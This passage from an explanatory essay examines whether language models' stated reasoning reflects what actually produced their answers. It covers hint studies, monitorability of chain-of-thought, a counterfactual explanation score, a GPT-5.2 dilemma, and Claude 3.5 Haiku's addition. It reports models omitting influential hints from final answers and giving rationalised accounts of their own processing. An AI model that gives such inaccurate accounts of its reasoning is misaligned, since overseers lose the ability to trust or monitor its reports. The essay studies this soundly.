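These rates depend partly on how researchers measure them. Young found that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

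The reasons a model gives also depend on which text one reads, since many models write private reasoning before the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint was mentioned in the private reasoning but not in the answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. The study looked for keywords, so it may have counted hints that were mentioned only to be dismissed. Still, someone like Herbert, who sees only the final answer, would often miss an influence that the private reasoning mentions.

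A model can also write its private reasoning after it has more or less decided. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who applied probes to models' activations before the models had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether a model would use a hint, and they were as accurate as another language model that read all of the model's reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

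The same paper reports that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Consistent with this, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models mentioned a hint much more often if it was an equation they had to work out than if it gave the answer directly. This is a problem for April because a language model can rank a CV without writing anything first, so any reasoning it does write may have little influence on the ranking.

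The problem persists in newer models. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra suggests the model's written reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. They also write that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

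Hint tests are designed to find failures, so they don't show how much people can learn from models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by testing whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answers to similar questions. In one task, which is close to April's case, the model reads an employee's profile and predicts whether the employee will soon leave.

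Another language model then sees a second profile, which differs from the first in at most two features, and predicts what the first model will say about it. It does this once with the explanation and once without. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it supplies 6 of the 20 missing points, so the score is 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, and the scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

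Because the profiles differ so little, an explanation that cites something merely correlated with the real reason will often lead to a wrong prediction. The test is therefore stricter than checking whether an explanation fits a system's past outputs.

Mayne and colleagues also tested something like Nisbett and Wilson's theory. If models explain themselves only by guessing what would plausibly cause an answer, another model that gave the same answer should explain it equally well. The researchers swapped in explanations from such models and found that the original ones scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that others lack. But the other models' explanations still scored between 28% and 33%, so most of the benefit came from information an outsider could have supplied.

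Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, although its stated principle called for going straight on in both cases.

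A person who did this would be breaking a commitment, but GPT-5.2 answered the two questions separately, so it had no record of the principle when it chose to swerve. The example is evidence that the principle doesn't explain the model's first answer, but it doesn't show whether the model would have followed the principle if reminded of it.

### How a model says it adds 36 and 59

Simple addition allows an unusually clear comparison between a model's processing and its explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path estimated the total at around 92, while another, running in parallel, used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the total must end in 5. Together these gave 95.

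When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph, which only approximates the model's processing, contains nothing like this procedure. The model had presumably learned how people explain sums from human-written text, and had learned separately to do the sums. This is much like Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people explain themselves using a theory they share with everyone else.

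The model's answer is false as a description of what it did, and it is doubtful as an idealisation. Carrying gives the right total for any two numbers, so it predicts the model's output whenever the model is correct, but it may not predict the model's mistakes. If the rough estimate were ten too high, the parallel paths would give 105, whereas someone who forgot to carry the 1 would get 85. An idealisation is also a deliberate falsehood, and nothing suggests that the model chose the school method as a useful simplification or warned anyone about the difference.

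"Rationalisation" seems the best word for this explanation, as long as it doesn't imply an intention to deceive. The explanation gives excellent normative reasons for believing that the answer is 95, but those considerations didn't produce the answer. The rationalisation objection to surrogate models is similar, except that it concerns explanations from a second model, whereas here the model is explaining itself. This hardly matters for a sum, because anyone can check the answer by carrying the 1 themselves.

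The same written reasoning could be a rationalisation in one setting and a true account of the model's reasons in another. If a model had to add two very long numbers and wrote out each carried digit, later steps would depend on earlier ones, and changing a digit would change the total. Whether a stated reason is a rationalisation therefore depends on the role it played in producing the answer, which readers can't tell from the wording.

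Nobody has independent proof that April should come last, so the difference matters in her case. Suppose a language model cites her three employers as its reason for ranking her last, and Herbert confirms that they counted against her by changing the number and asking again. The model's explanation might still be wrong if it adds that every extra employer carries the same penalty, when the penalty really depends on experience. It would then give a real reason but a false account of how the model weighed it. Herbert could use that account as an idealisation only if he knew which applicants it was roughly right for.
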